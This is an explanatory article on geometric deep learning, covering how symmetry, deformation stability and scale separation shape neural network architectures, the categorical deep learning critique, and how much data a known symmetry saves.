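# Geometric deep learning: how neural networks encode symmetry and distance, and what that supports away from the data

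## What inductive bias, symmetry and distance mean

Geometric deep learning bases the design of a neural network on the geometry of its data. A photograph is a flat grid of pixels, a molecule is a set of atoms joined by bonds, and a global weather map covers a sphere. Each has transformations that change nothing important, such as shifting the picture sideways or renumbering the atoms, and each has its own way to measure the distance between two points. Researchers build these facts into the network before training so that it does not have to learn them from examples. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known formulation of this approach.

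### Many functions fit the same data

Supervised learning starts from a finite list of inputs with their correct answers. Some unknown function produced the answers, and the learner has to find a function that agrees with it on new inputs too. The examples alone don't determine which function that is. For example, the curve y = x + c·sin(πx) passes through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) for every value of c, but its value at x = ½ is ½ + c, which can be any number. *Towards Geometric Deep Learning*, a historical essay in The Gradient, points out that infinitely many continuous functions pass through any finite collection of points.

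Neural networks widen the choice further. Theorems from around 1990 show that a wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Modern networks also tend to have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. It can be an explicit rule. *Foundations of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of the textbook the same four researchers are drafting, expresses the rule as minimising a chosen measure of complexity over all functions that match every example. If complexity means total bending (the integral of the squared second derivative), the least complex function through the two points above is the straight line. The preference can also come from the training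 procedure without being specified. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. When it starts from zero on a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Geometric deep learning introduces inductive bias mostly through the architecture, which rules out some functions before training begins.

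### The curse of dimensionality

The most familiar preference is for smooth functions. A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs. If the multiple is 1, the function is 1-Lipschitz:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A sample then determines f to within ε at every point within a distance ε. To know f everywhere to that accuracy, the learner needs a sample near every point. A grid with spacing ε has about 1/ε points along each axis, so it has about ε^(−d) points in d dimensions. An accuracy of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100 samples in 2 dimensions and 10¹⁰ in 10 dimensions. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the same formula gives 10^3072 samples, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

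A better learning algorithm does not help in the worst case. Bronstein and colleagues argue this with a function made of small bumps, one in each of the 2^d corner regions of a d-dimensional cube, each pointing up or down. The sign of one bump carries no information about the others, so a learner can only guess the signs in regions it has not sampled. The cube has 1,024 regions in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ in 100.

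The mathematician Richard Bellman named the problem the curse of dimensionality. *Learning in High Dimension*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, quotes his 1957 description of dimensionality as "a curse which has hung over the head of the physicist and astronomer".

If the function is smoother, with s well-behaved derivatives, the count falls to roughly ε^(−d/s), but the saving is substantial only when s grows in proportion to d. For the small image above, reducing the count to 1,000 would take about a thousand derivatives, and there is no reason to expect the function that separates cats from dogs to have that many. Another approach is to assume that the answer depends only on a few combinations of the input values. Shallow networks can exploit this where it is true, but Bronstein and colleagues consider it unrealistic for images, speech or chemistry, where fine detail and long-range relations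 matter.

These are worst-case counts over a whole cube of possible inputs. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel patterns, and the Oxford slides list this "manifold assumption" as a frequent property of data. So although the counts show that generic smoothness is too weak a preference, any particular task may still be learnable.

### Domains, signals and symmetries

Geometric deep learning starts from the fact that an input with thousands of dimensions often consists of data measured on a space with very few. That space is called the domain, and a signal assigns a value to each of its points. For the 32 by 32 image, the domain is a two-dimensional grid of 1,024 points, and the signal gives each point three colour values. For a molecule, the domain is a graph, a set of nodes (the atoms) with edges between some of them (the bonds), and the signal gives each node its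 chemical element. In some tasks, such as those involving a collection of scanned three-dimensional shapes, the domain varies from one example to the next and is itself the input.

A symmetry is an invertible transformation that preserves some chosen structure. Turning an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees is a symmetry because the triangle looks the same afterwards. Doing one symmetry after another gives another symmetry, and so does undoing one. A set of symmetries closed under both operations is a symmetry group. The triangle's full group has six members: three reflections, the turns by 120 and 240 degrees, and the transformation that leaves everything in place. The renumberings of n atoms form a group with n! members, which is 3,628,800 for ten atoms.

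The person who designs a network has to choose which transformations should leave its answer unchanged, and can choose wrongly. Flipping a tissue sample under the microscope gives an equally valid picture, but the mirror image of a road sign may mean something else. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, another of the draft chapters, concludes from the example of the digits that symmetries are "inherently a user-specified notion".

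A transformation of the domain carries over to signals. If g moves the points of the grid, the transformed image g·x has at point u the colour that x had at the point g came from:

(g·x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u).

When g shifts an image three pixels to the right, pixel u now has the colour that was three pixels to its left.

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs reachable from it by applying the group's transformations. All shifted copies of one photograph form an orbit, as do all descriptions of one molecule that differ only in how its atoms are numbered. Water has three atoms and so six renumberings, but its orbit contains only three different descriptions (oxygen first, second or third), because swapping the two hydrogens leaves the description unchanged.

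A function f is invariant if its output stays the same when the group transforms the input:

f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group.

Whether a photograph contains a cat should not depend on where the cat is in the frame, and the boiling point of a substance does not depend on how a chemist numbered the atoms. An invariant function is constant on each orbit, meaning that it gives the same output for all inputs that the symmetry transformations turn into one another.

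A function is equivariant if its output transforms in a prescribed way when the input does:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

If the picture moves, a program that outlines the cat should move the outline with it. If the atoms are renumbered, a program that predicts the electric charge on each atom should return the same charges in the new order. The input and output may be different kinds of object, and g may act differently on each. In an example from the draft chapter on symmetry groups in *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, the same rotation acts on a brain scan by moving its volume elements and on the scan's orientation by multiplying a 3 by 3 matrix. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output.

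Symmetry acts as an inductive bias by ruling out functions that violate it. In the example with two data points, if the designer knows that x and −x must give the same answer, that rules out every function of the form y = x + c·sin(πx), because they all equal −1 at x = −1, where the answer has to be 1. The parabola y = x² is still allowed, and so is y = x² + c·sin²(πx) for every c. That leaves infinitely many candidates, so the learner still needs some other preference to choose among them.

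A transformation that swaps two inputs with the same label and leaves every other input in place preserves all labels, so it is a symmetry of the labelling. Someone who knew every such swap would need only one labelled example per class. But, as *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* observes, nobody is likely to know these swaps without already knowing the labels. Designers therefore rely on the symmetries of the domain, which they can know in advance.

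### Distance on graphs and curved surfaces

A metric assigns a distance d(u, v) to every pair of points and obeys three conditions. The distance is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter: d(u, v) ≤ d(u, w) + d(w, v). The straight-line distance between two pixels is a metric, and so is the smallest number of bonds on a path between two atoms in a molecule. A pseudometric obeys the same conditions, except that it may also be zero between different objects. One example is the difference in the number of atoms between two molecules, which is zero for water and carbon dioxide because both have three atoms.

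A distance determines a group of symmetries called isometries. An isometry is a transformation g that preserves the distance between any two points u and v, so that d(gu, gv) = d(u, v). With the usual straight-line distance, the isometries of the plane are shifts, rotations, reflections and their combinations. A different distance can give a different group.

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far apart two points are along a curved surface. The North and South Poles are about 12,700 kilometres apart through the Earth and about 20,000 kilometres apart along its surface. When a person touches thumb to forefinger, the straight-line distance between the tips is zero, but the path over the skin runs down one finger and up the other. Bending the fingers changes the straight-line distances a lot but the distances along the skin, called geodesic distances, very little. A program that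 should recognise the hand in any pose can therefore benefit from using geodesic distances. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* counts two surfaces as equivalent in this sense when a map between them preserves geodesic distances.

A graph has connections but need not have positions, so a drawing of it can suggest closeness that does not exist in the graph. If one bond in a ring of ten atoms is broken, the two atoms it joined go from one step apart to nine, though the drawing hardly changes.

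The difficulty also affects the smoothness assumption, which relies on distance between whole inputs. In an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel reverses the colour of every pixel. The two images are as far apart as black-and-white images can be in straight-line distance between their lists of pixel values, yet a viewer sees the same stripes in both. Assuming only that f is Lipschitz in this distance gives no grounds for predicting similar outputs for the two images, whereas shift invariance requires the outputs to be identical.

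### New samples and out-of-distribution inputs

Statements about how well a learner will do on new inputs usually assume that a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates all examples, old and new, independently. Under that assumption, a test on held-out examples is informative. For a function chosen beforehand and an error measure between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average error on N fresh examples differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²N). With 1,000 examples, the probability of a difference greater than 0.05 is below 1.4 percent.

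The bound does not cover data from any other source. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs the training data were drawn from, such as a molecule of 200 atoms for a network trained on molecules of at most 20, or a photograph taken at night for one trained on daylight scenes. *Foundations of Supervised Learning* calls the single-source assumption a simplification made to obtain theoretical guarantees, and notes that many methods give useful results without it. Useful results in practice are weaker than a guarantee, and a network's stated confidence may not reveal the difference, because uncertainty from lack of data is separate from uncertainty due to noise in the outcome.

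A correct symmetry lets a network generalize to some inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose every training photograph is upright and the correct answer doesn't depend on rotation. An upside-down photograph is then out of distribution, but a rotation-invariant network gives it the same answer as the upright version, and is right whenever that answer is right. This works only within the orbits of familiar inputs. The 200-atom molecule is not a renumbering of any smaller one, so permutation symmetry alone does not determine the answer for it. Where the symmetry is false, as with 6 and 9, the network still gives both inputs the same answer and gets at least one of them wrong.

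### From Erlangen to the 2021 text

The idea of organising a field by its symmetries comes from geometry. By the middle of the nineteenth century mathematicians had several geometries besides Euclid's, but no clear account of how they were related. In 1872 Felix Klein, a new professor at Erlangen, published a research prospectus that became known as the Erlangen Programme. He proposed to define a geometry by a space and a group of transformations, and to study the properties that the group leaves unchanged. Larger groups preserve fewer properties. Euclidean geometry allows shifts, rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Affine geometry also allows stretching and shearing, which can change lengths but keep parallel lines parallel. Projective geometry adds changes of perspective, which keep straight lines straight but can make parallel lines meet.

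Klein's scheme did not cover Bernhard Riemann's general curved spaces. Élie Cartan's work extended the scheme to include them about fifty years later, in the 1920s, according to The Gradient.

Bronstein and colleagues thought deep learning was in a similar state to geometry in Klein's youth. It had a "veritable zoo" of architectures and few principles to connect them. They wanted to describe the successful architectures in common mathematical terms and to provide a procedure, the geometric deep learning blueprint, for constructing new ones. They considered only architectures and left aside most questions about how to train them. Bronstein, Bruna, Yann LeCun and two others had already used the term "geometric deep learning" in 2017, in the title of an article on non-Euclidean data.

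Michael Bronstein, Joan Bruna, Taco Cohen and Petar Veličković, who wrote the 2021 text, have since been expanding it into a textbook for MIT Press. Publication has been delayed. Bruna's web page lists the year as 2023, but in early December 2026 the *GDL Book* page still had draft chapters, free to read, and listed 2026 as the year of the final version.

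## The geometric deep learning blueprint and its claims

Bronstein and colleagues build their blueprint on three assumptions about the function a network has to learn. The function respects the symmetries of the domain. It changes only slightly when the input is slightly deformed. It depends on local details that a network can summarise at coarser and coarser scales. They call these assumptions geometric priors, a prior being something the designer assumes before seeing any data.

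### Symmetry

Averaging can make any function invariant. Given a function f and a finite group G, the averaged function is

(Sf)(x) = the mean of f(g·x) over all g in G.

Suppose f predicts 3 for a photograph and 5 for its mirror image, and the right answer for both is 4.5. The squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 1.25. Averaging the two predictions gives 4 for both images, with a squared error of 0.25. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* proves that averaging predictions over all transformed versions of an input never increases the expected squared error, provided that those versions have the same correct answer and are equally likely in the data.

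Averaging often takes too much computation to use directly. For a molecule of ten atoms, it requires 3,628,800 evaluations of f, one for each renumbering of the atoms. Symmetry also removes few dimensions. Shifting and rotating a flat image takes three numbers, two for the shift and one for the angle, while a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. According to the draft chapter, symmetry alone does not break the curse of dimensionality, although it can save many training examples.

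### Stability to small deformations

Exact symmetries also leave out many harmless transformations. If two cars drive in opposite directions, no single shift turns one video frame into the next, yet the scene is still two cars on a road. One apparent fix is to treat every small warp as a symmetry too.

Small warps, however, do not form a group, because a group must contain the result of applying any of its members in succession. Stretching an image by 1 percent is a small deformation, but 70 such stretches double its width. A function invariant to every small stretch would therefore be invariant to large ones too. This would be a mistake in classifying handwritten digits, because a deformation can turn a one into a seven, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*.

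Bronstein and colleagues therefore replace exact invariance with a bound. Let τ be a deformation of the domain, and let ρ(τ)x be the signal x after the deformation. The cost c(τ) measures how far τ is from the chosen symmetry group and is zero for members of the group. A function f is stable if

‖f(ρ(τ)x) − f(x)‖ ≤ C c(τ) ‖x‖

for every signal x and every deformation τ, with the same constant C throughout. Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the signal. When τ is an exact symmetry, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality reduces to invariance. Otherwise the output may change, but at most in proportion to the cost. The condition resembles the Lipschitz condition, with the amount of warping in place of the pixel-by-pixel distance. Shifting the black and white stripes by one pixel now costs nothing.

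For images, a common choice of c²(τ) is the integral of the squared gradient of the displacement. A shift moves every point by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. A 1 percent horizontal stretch moves each pixel 0.01 pixels further than its left-hand neighbour, so the gradient is 0.01 everywhere. A similar inequality covers changes to the domain itself, such as a few new friendships in a social network, but it requires a distance between domains.

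### Fourier and wavelet descriptions of a warped signal

A function can be exactly invariant to shifts and still violate the stability inequality. The standard example uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a signal as a sum of pure oscillations. For each frequency ξ it gives a complex number x̂(ξ), whose modulus is the strength of the oscillation and whose phase gives its position. Shifting the signal by v multiplies x̂(ξ) by e^(−iξv), which has modulus 1, so the Fourier modulus |x̂(ξ)| does not change.

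Playing a recording 1 percent too slowly lowers every frequency by 1 percent. A tone that lasts a tenth of a second produces a peak about 10 hertz wide in the Fourier modulus. For a tone at 100 hertz, the peak moves by 1 hertz and still overlaps almost entirely with its old position, but for a tone at 10,000 hertz, it moves by 100 hertz and hardly overlaps at all. The distance between the old and new moduli of the 10,000-hertz tone is about √2 times the size of the signal, as large as for two unrelated tones.

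Even with a smaller stretch, a high enough frequency produces the same separation, so no constant C works for all signals. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, gives the general rule that stretching by a small factor s changes the modulus of a tone at frequency ξ by roughly |s||ξ| times the size of the signal, as long as the two peaks still overlap.

A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation. The wavelet transform compares the signal with copies of one wavelet, placed at every position and stretched or squeezed to many lengths. Squeezing a wavelet to half its length doubles both its frequency and the width of the band of frequencies it picks up, so a wavelet centred on 10,000 hertz covers a band 100 times as wide as one centred on 100 hertz. Playing the signal 1 percent faster or slower moves a tone at either frequency by the same small fraction of its band, so the transform's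 output changes in proportion to the stretch at every frequency.

The wavelet transform W is not invariant, since its output moves along with the signal. Its useful property is approximate equivariance. If the gradient of the displacement is at most ε, then

‖ρ(τ)(Wx) − W(ρ(τ)x)‖ / ‖x‖ = O(ε),

meaning that warping before the transform gives nearly the same result as warping after it, with a relative difference of order ε. This is the simplified form in Bronstein and colleagues. Mallat's full bound also has a logarithmic factor and a term for the second derivatives of the displacement.

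Averaging the wavelet output over all positions would make it invariant to shifts, but the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel, so the average is zero for every signal. Any other linear shift-invariant summary of the output is also zero, so a nonlinear step has to come between the wavelets and the average. Bruna and Mallat require this step to commute with deformations, which forces it to act on each value separately. If it must also preserve the size of signals and never increase the distance between them, it must be the absolute value, up to a constant phase factor.

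The average of the absolute values is invariant and stable, but it discards how they vary from place to place. A second round of wavelets and absolute values recovers some of that variation, and further rounds recover more. The result is a scattering network, a convolutional network whose filters are fixed wavelets. Mallat proved that it satisfies a stability bound of the required kind, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of layers. Bruna and Mallat used it to match or beat the best methods of 2012 on handwritten digits and textures, without learning any filters. They also showed two very different images that the first layer's averages could not distinguish but the second layer's could.

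These proofs do not extend automatically to networks that learn their filters. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) tested such networks by comparing how much their output changed under smooth warps and under random changes of the same size. The ratio of the first squared change to the second is near 1 if a network is no more stable to warps than to random changes. On four image datasets, training the best architectures of the time reduced this ratio by several orders of magnitude, and networks with lower ratios had lower test errors. The ratio stayed near 1 in fully connected networks and simple convolutional ones.

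*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis, adds that the best architectures were not stable before training and needed about a thousand examples to become so. The networks therefore had to learn stability to deformations from data, because convolutional structure alone did not provide it. The correlation between stability and test error also does not show whether stability causes the better performance.

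### Scale separation

Even with deformation stability, Bronstein and colleagues find that too many candidate functions remain. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* motivates their third prior with an analogy from physics, in which a cat detector is like an energy function of many particles, one per pixel. The simplest such function adds up a separate score for each pixel. It is easy to learn, but it gives a photograph and a scrambled copy the same total. Letting every pixel interact with every other brings back the curse of dimensionality. The compromise is to add up scores for small neighbourhoods:

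H(x) = Σᵢ h(pixel i and its neighbours).

With 3 by 3 neighbourhoods and three colours, the local function h has 27 inputs instead of 3,072. Learning a Lipschitz function of 27 inputs to an accuracy of 0.1 would still take about 10²⁷ samples in the worst case, so h has to be simple in some further way to be learnable in practice.

To recognise an object larger than a neighbourhood, a network needs information from further away. Scale separation assumes that the network can first process local details and then pass a summary to a coarser grid. This is written f ≈ f′ ∘ P, where P produces the coarse signal and f′ computes the answer from it. A thumbnail may be enough to tell a bus from a bicycle, so P can discard fine detail. For telling brick from grass, P should measure the texture in small patches, and f′ only needs to average the measurements. The assumption is a poor fit for tasks such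 as deciding whether two fingerprints at opposite edges of an image match, which requires fine detail from both places at once.

Coarsening also needs a notion of which points are near one another. Grids, graphs and surfaces have one, but a bare set does not.

### Building the network

The simplest design would use one layer that is both linear and invariant, but such a layer can compute very little. If f is invariant, f(x) equals the mean of f(g·x) over the group. If f is also linear, the mean can move inside:

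f(x) = mean of f(g·x) = f(mean of g·x).

The output therefore depends only on the average of all transformed copies of the input. If the transformations are shifts that wrap around the edges of an image, that average is a uniform patch of the image's mean colour, so no linear shift-invariant function can distinguish a picture of a cat from the same picture with its pixels scrambled.

The blueprint starts with a linear equivariant layer B, which satisfies B(g·x) = g·B(x) for every symmetry g, and leaves invariance until the end. On a grid, this layer is a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. The layer's output is another signal, so it still contains information about where things are.

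A nonlinearity σ then acts on each value separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without it, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A shift only moves values from one point to another, so applying σ before or after the shift gives the same result, and the combination of B and σ is equivariant. This can fail when the group also changes the values. For example, rotating a wind map also turns its arrows, so applying σ to each coordinate of an arrow would generally break equivariance.

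Local pooling P then merges nearby points, for instance by keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. After several rounds, an invariant readout A, such as a sum over all remaining points, gives the final answer. The complete network is

f = A ∘ σ_J ∘ B_J ∘ P_{J−1} ∘ … ∘ P₁ ∘ σ₁ ∘ B₁,

which runs from right to left. Each equivariant step passes the transformation on to the next, and A removes it.

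Ordinary pooling makes this invariance approximate. If the values on a ring are (1, 1, 0, 0), keeping the larger value in each block of two gives (1, 0), which sums to 1. Shifting the values by one place gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which pools to (1, 1) and sums to 2. The sum is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by whole blocks.

A shallow network with one equivariant layer and a suitable readout can approximate any invariant function. Bronstein and colleagues still recommend many local layers, because one global step can be unstable, as the Fourier modulus is. The receptive field of an output value is the region of the input that can affect it. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, it grows by two pixels per layer and is 33 pixels wide after 16 layers. If pooling halves the grid between layers, the receptive field is 38 pixels wide after four layers.

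Different choices of domain and group lead to different familiar architectures. The following table adds examples of data to the draft chapter's list, which has one more row than the 2021 version.

| Architecture | Domain | Symmetry group | Example of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (CNN) | Grid | Shifts | Photographs |
| Spherical CNN | Sphere or the rotation group SO(3) | Rotations, SO(3) | Global weather maps |
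| Mesh CNN | Curved surface | Isometries, or changes of local reference direction, SO(2) | Scanned bodies |
| Graph neural network | Graph | Permutations of the nodes | Social networks |
| Deep Sets | Set | Permutations | Unordered collections of points |
| Transformer | Complete graph, with every pair of nodes connected | Permutations | Text |
| E(3) graph network | Graph with positions in space | Permutations, together with shifts, rotations and reflections, E(3) | Molecules in three dimensions |
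| Long short-term memory network (LSTM) | One-dimensional grid | Time warping | Speech |

The entry for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, describes their core operation, which treats the input as an unordered collection. Word order matters in text, so designers add each word's position to the input.

### Counting weights on four nodes

A small example shows how a symmetry group restricts a linear layer. Suppose that each of four nodes has one number, and the layer returns one new number for each node. Every output can depend on every input, so the layer has 4 × 4 = 16 weights. Let w_ij be the weight with which input j enters output i. The layer is equivariant under a renumbering π exactly when

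w_π(i)π(j) = w_ij for every i and j.

If the four nodes form a ring and π is a shift by one place, the weight from node 2 to node 1 must equal the weights from 3 to 2, from 4 to 3 and from 1 to 4. The same reasoning divides all 16 weights into four groups of four equal weights. Bronstein and colleagues note that a matrix commutes with shifts if and only if it has this repeating pattern, which makes it a convolution. Convolution therefore follows from the symmetry alone.

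If every permutation is a symmetry, any pair of different nodes can be renumbered as any other pair, so all 12 weights between different nodes must be equal, and so must the 4 weights that connect nodes to themselves. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

| Output | No symmetry | Cyclic shifts | All permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | w₁₁ w₁₂ w₁₃ w₁₄ | a b c d | a b b b |
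| Node 2 | w₂₁ w₂₂ w₂₃ w₂₄ | d a b c | b a b b |
| Node 3 | w₃₁ w₃₂ w₃₃ w₃₄ | c d a b | b b a b |
| Node 4 | w₄₁ w₄₂ w₄₃ w₄₄ | b c d a | b b b a |
| Free weights | 16 | 4 | 2 |

*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) derives the number two differently. Any list of numbers splits into its mean and the deviations from the mean. For example, the list (4, 2, 1, 1) has mean 2 and deviations (2, 0, −1, −1). Permutations never mix the two parts, and an equivariant linear layer can only multiply each part by its own constant. In the table's notation, the layer multiplies the mean by a + 3b and the deviations by a − b.

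The difference grows with the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes, there are 1,000,000 weights without symmetry, 1,000 with cyclic shifts and still 2 with all permutations. Scale separation reduces the shift-equivariant count further, since a filter that covers only a node and its two neighbours has three weights.

Fewer weights also mean fewer possible functions. The cyclic layer can subtract each node's value from the next node's, with a = −1, b = 1 and c = d = 0. The two-weight layer cannot do this because it treats all other nodes alike. If it matters which nodes are neighbours, the layer also needs the connections as input, and a permutation has to renumber them together with the nodes. A linear layer that turns one 4 by 4 table of connections into another has 256 weights, which permutation symmetry reduces to 15. Bronstein and colleagues point out that the number stays at 15 for larger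 graphs.

### What the authors claim and concede

Bronstein and colleagues claim that their framework gives a common mathematical description of the most successful architectures, including convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, and transformers. The table is good evidence for this. But most of its architectures existed before 2021, and their inventors did not all start from symmetry, so the framework mostly describes them after the fact, which is a weaker achievement than predicting them.

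They also claim to offer a procedure for constructing new architectures. A designer chooses a domain and a group, solves the equivariance condition to find the allowed linear layers, and assembles them according to the formula. Taco Cohen and Max Welling had already derived group-equivariant convolutional networks from symmetry in 2016.

The most ambitious claim concerns the curse of dimensionality. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the draft textbook, calls the use of known symmetries a "powerful and classical remedy" against it. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, the more technical chapter, says more cautiously that neither symmetry nor deformation stability is sufficient. The remedy therefore depends heavily on scale separation, but the chapter leaves the analysis of scale separation's statistical benefits to future work. The three priors together are a plausible remedy, but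 the text does not prove how many samples they save.

*Geometric Deep Learning: Grids, Groups, Graphs, Geodesics, and Gauges* also concedes that the priors are only "necessary conditions" and do not prescribe a particular architecture. Graph networks, Deep Sets and transformers, for example, are different architectures that all have permutation symmetry. The designer still has to choose the number and width of the layers, the nonlinearity and the pooling method. The designer also chooses the symmetry, and that choice can be wrong, as the digits 6 and 9 showed.

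### The reply from categorical deep learning

Petar Veličković, one of the four authors, later co-wrote a paper that considers the language of symmetry groups too narrow. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) objects that every member of a group must have an inverse, while many useful operations have none. For example, a route-finding algorithm that compares two paths keeps the shorter length and discards the longer one, so the longer length can't be recovered from the result. A network meant to imitate such an algorithm needs a constraint that groups cannot express.

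They also object that the blueprint's procedure is practical only where someone knows how to solve the equivariance condition. They add that it mostly treats one linear layer at a time and does not explain the choice of nonlinearity, which can affect performance considerably.

Their alternative comes from category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. Arrows compose, as symmetries do, but they need not be reversible. A group is a category with a single object and only reversible arrows. Equivariance is then one example of a broader requirement that a function be compatible with the operations that build up its input.

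Lists are the simplest case. A list is either empty or consists of a first item h followed by a shorter list t. A function f respects this structure if

f(empty) = r₀ and f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

If r₀ is 0 and r₁ is addition, f sums the list, so f(3, 5, 2) = 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)) = 10. If r₁ is a small neural network, f is a recurrent network that uses the same weights at every position. The equations constrain f as an equivariance condition would, even though putting an item at the front of a list changes the list and so is not a symmetry. Gavranović and colleagues derive similar equations for trees and for machines that update an internal state. They also formalize weight sharing as copying one set of parameters to several places, which lets them treat nonlinear blocks that span several layers.

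The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, an enthusiastic comment written a few weeks after the position paper appeared, suggests that designers could build the grammar of a programming language into a network almost mechanically. The position paper derives known architectures but reports no experiments showing that its categorical language leads to better ones. It offers a theory of nonlinearities only as a hope for future work. It also acknowledges that its results depend on choosing the right category, just as geometric deep learning depends on choosing the right group.

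Later work has made parts of the proposal more concrete. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, July 2026) treats data on points, edges and faces, where an edge can belong to a face but not the reverse. Maruyama characterises all linear layers that respect this one-way order and proves that networks built from them can approximate any continuous function that respects it. *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Astwood, 2026) works out a special case of Maruyama's more general category-based networks, for smooth spaces.

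The move from groups to categories has a precedent in mathematics. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane, who founded category theory, thought it could be "regarded as a continuation of the Klein Erlangen Programme", and Bronstein and colleagues quote them in their 2021 preface. The *GDL Book* page now lists two Cambridge lectures called "Into the Realm Categorical" alongside the textbook's final chapter.

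## How much data a known symmetry saves

If the target function and the data distribution are both invariant, averaging a model's predictions over an orbit cannot raise the expected squared error. The proof takes a few lines and also gives the exact reduction in error.

### The orbit-averaging proof

Let f* be the target function, f any predictor and Sf the average of f over the group. The error of f splits into two parts:

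f − f* = (f − Sf) + (Sf − f*).

The second part is constant on each orbit, because Sf and f* are both invariant. The first part averages to zero over each orbit, because Sf is the average of f there. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, 2(f − Sf)(Sf − f*), which on each orbit is a constant times something with mean zero. It therefore vanishes, leaving

E|f − f*|² = E|f − Sf|² + E|Sf − f*|².

This is Pythagoras's theorem for functions. Averaging is an orthogonal projection, so it moves f at a right angle onto the set of invariant functions, landing on the nearest one. In the earlier example, the predictions were 3 and 5 and the right answer was 4.5. The mean squared error of 1.25 splits into 1 and 0.25, and averaging removes the 1.

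Averaging can increase the error if either the target or the data distribution is not invariant. Suppose f predicts 3 for a photograph and 5 for its mirror image, so the averaged prediction is 4 for both. If 3 and 5 are the right answers, the target is not invariant, and averaging raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If the right answer is 3 for both but mirror images never occur in the data, the distribution is not invariant, and averaging again raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

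*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) uses this identity to show that the gain is strictly positive unless f is already invariant. The paper extends the result to equivariant targets by averaging g⁻¹·f(g·x) instead of f(g·x). The identity also justifies test-time augmentation, a common method in which a trained model averages its predictions over several random transformations of the input. With enough transformations, this average approaches Sf, so under the two assumptions averaging helps regardless of which function the model has learned.

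### An exact answer for linear regression

The identity does not say how large E|f − Sf|² is for a trained model. Training might find a nearly symmetric function without help, and then building in the symmetry would gain little. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the gain for least-squares regression with d independent Gaussian inputs and an invariant linear target. With n > d + 1 examples and noise of variance σ², averaging lowers the expected squared error by

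σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent weight directions that average to zero under the group.

With 10 inputs and 31 examples, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 0.5σ² beyond the unavoidable noise. If the order of the inputs does not matter, all ten weights must be equal. This removes nine of the ten directions in which the weights can vary and saves 0.45σ². If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of the first input leaves the output unchanged, the first weight must be zero, which removes one direction and saves 0.05σ².

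This formula does not depend on the size of the group. The ten cyclic shifts also force all the weights to be equal, so they save as much data as all 3,628,800 permutations. A linear model is too simple to benefit from the other permutations.

### Finite groups multiply the samples

Group size does matter for more flexible models. If a function on the line satisfies f(x) = f(−x), each sample at x also gives the value at −x, which doubles the data. *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* gives the general rule of thumb that n samples under a finite symmetry group of size |G| are worth about |G|n samples without the symmetry.

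Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, illustrate the reason with a circle and its reflection in the vertical axis. Any reasonable function on the circle is a sum of a constant and multiples of the waves sin kθ and cos kθ. The reflection leaves unchanged only the constant, the sines with odd k and the cosines with even k. These are 2 of the 3 terms up to frequency 1, 11 of 21 up to frequency 10, and 101 of 201 up to frequency 100. The learner has about half as many coefficients to estimate from the same data, but the saving is close to a factor of two only when there is enough data to estimate many frequencies.

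*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) proves a general version for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and groups that permute the coordinates. It analyzes kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, and penalizes complicated functions. Averaging the similarity over the group makes the method invariant. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods in some regimes, so the results are relevant to networks too, but they do not cover networks in general.

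The gain approaches |G| as n grows, at a speed that depends on the group. Groups that contain small moves, such as swapping two coordinates and leaving the rest in place, reach their full gain slowly. In one experiment with 12 coordinates, Bietti and colleagues compared cyclic shifts within blocks of two, which form a group of 64, with cyclic shifts within blocks of six, which form a group of 36. The improvement appeared at a larger n for the group of 64.

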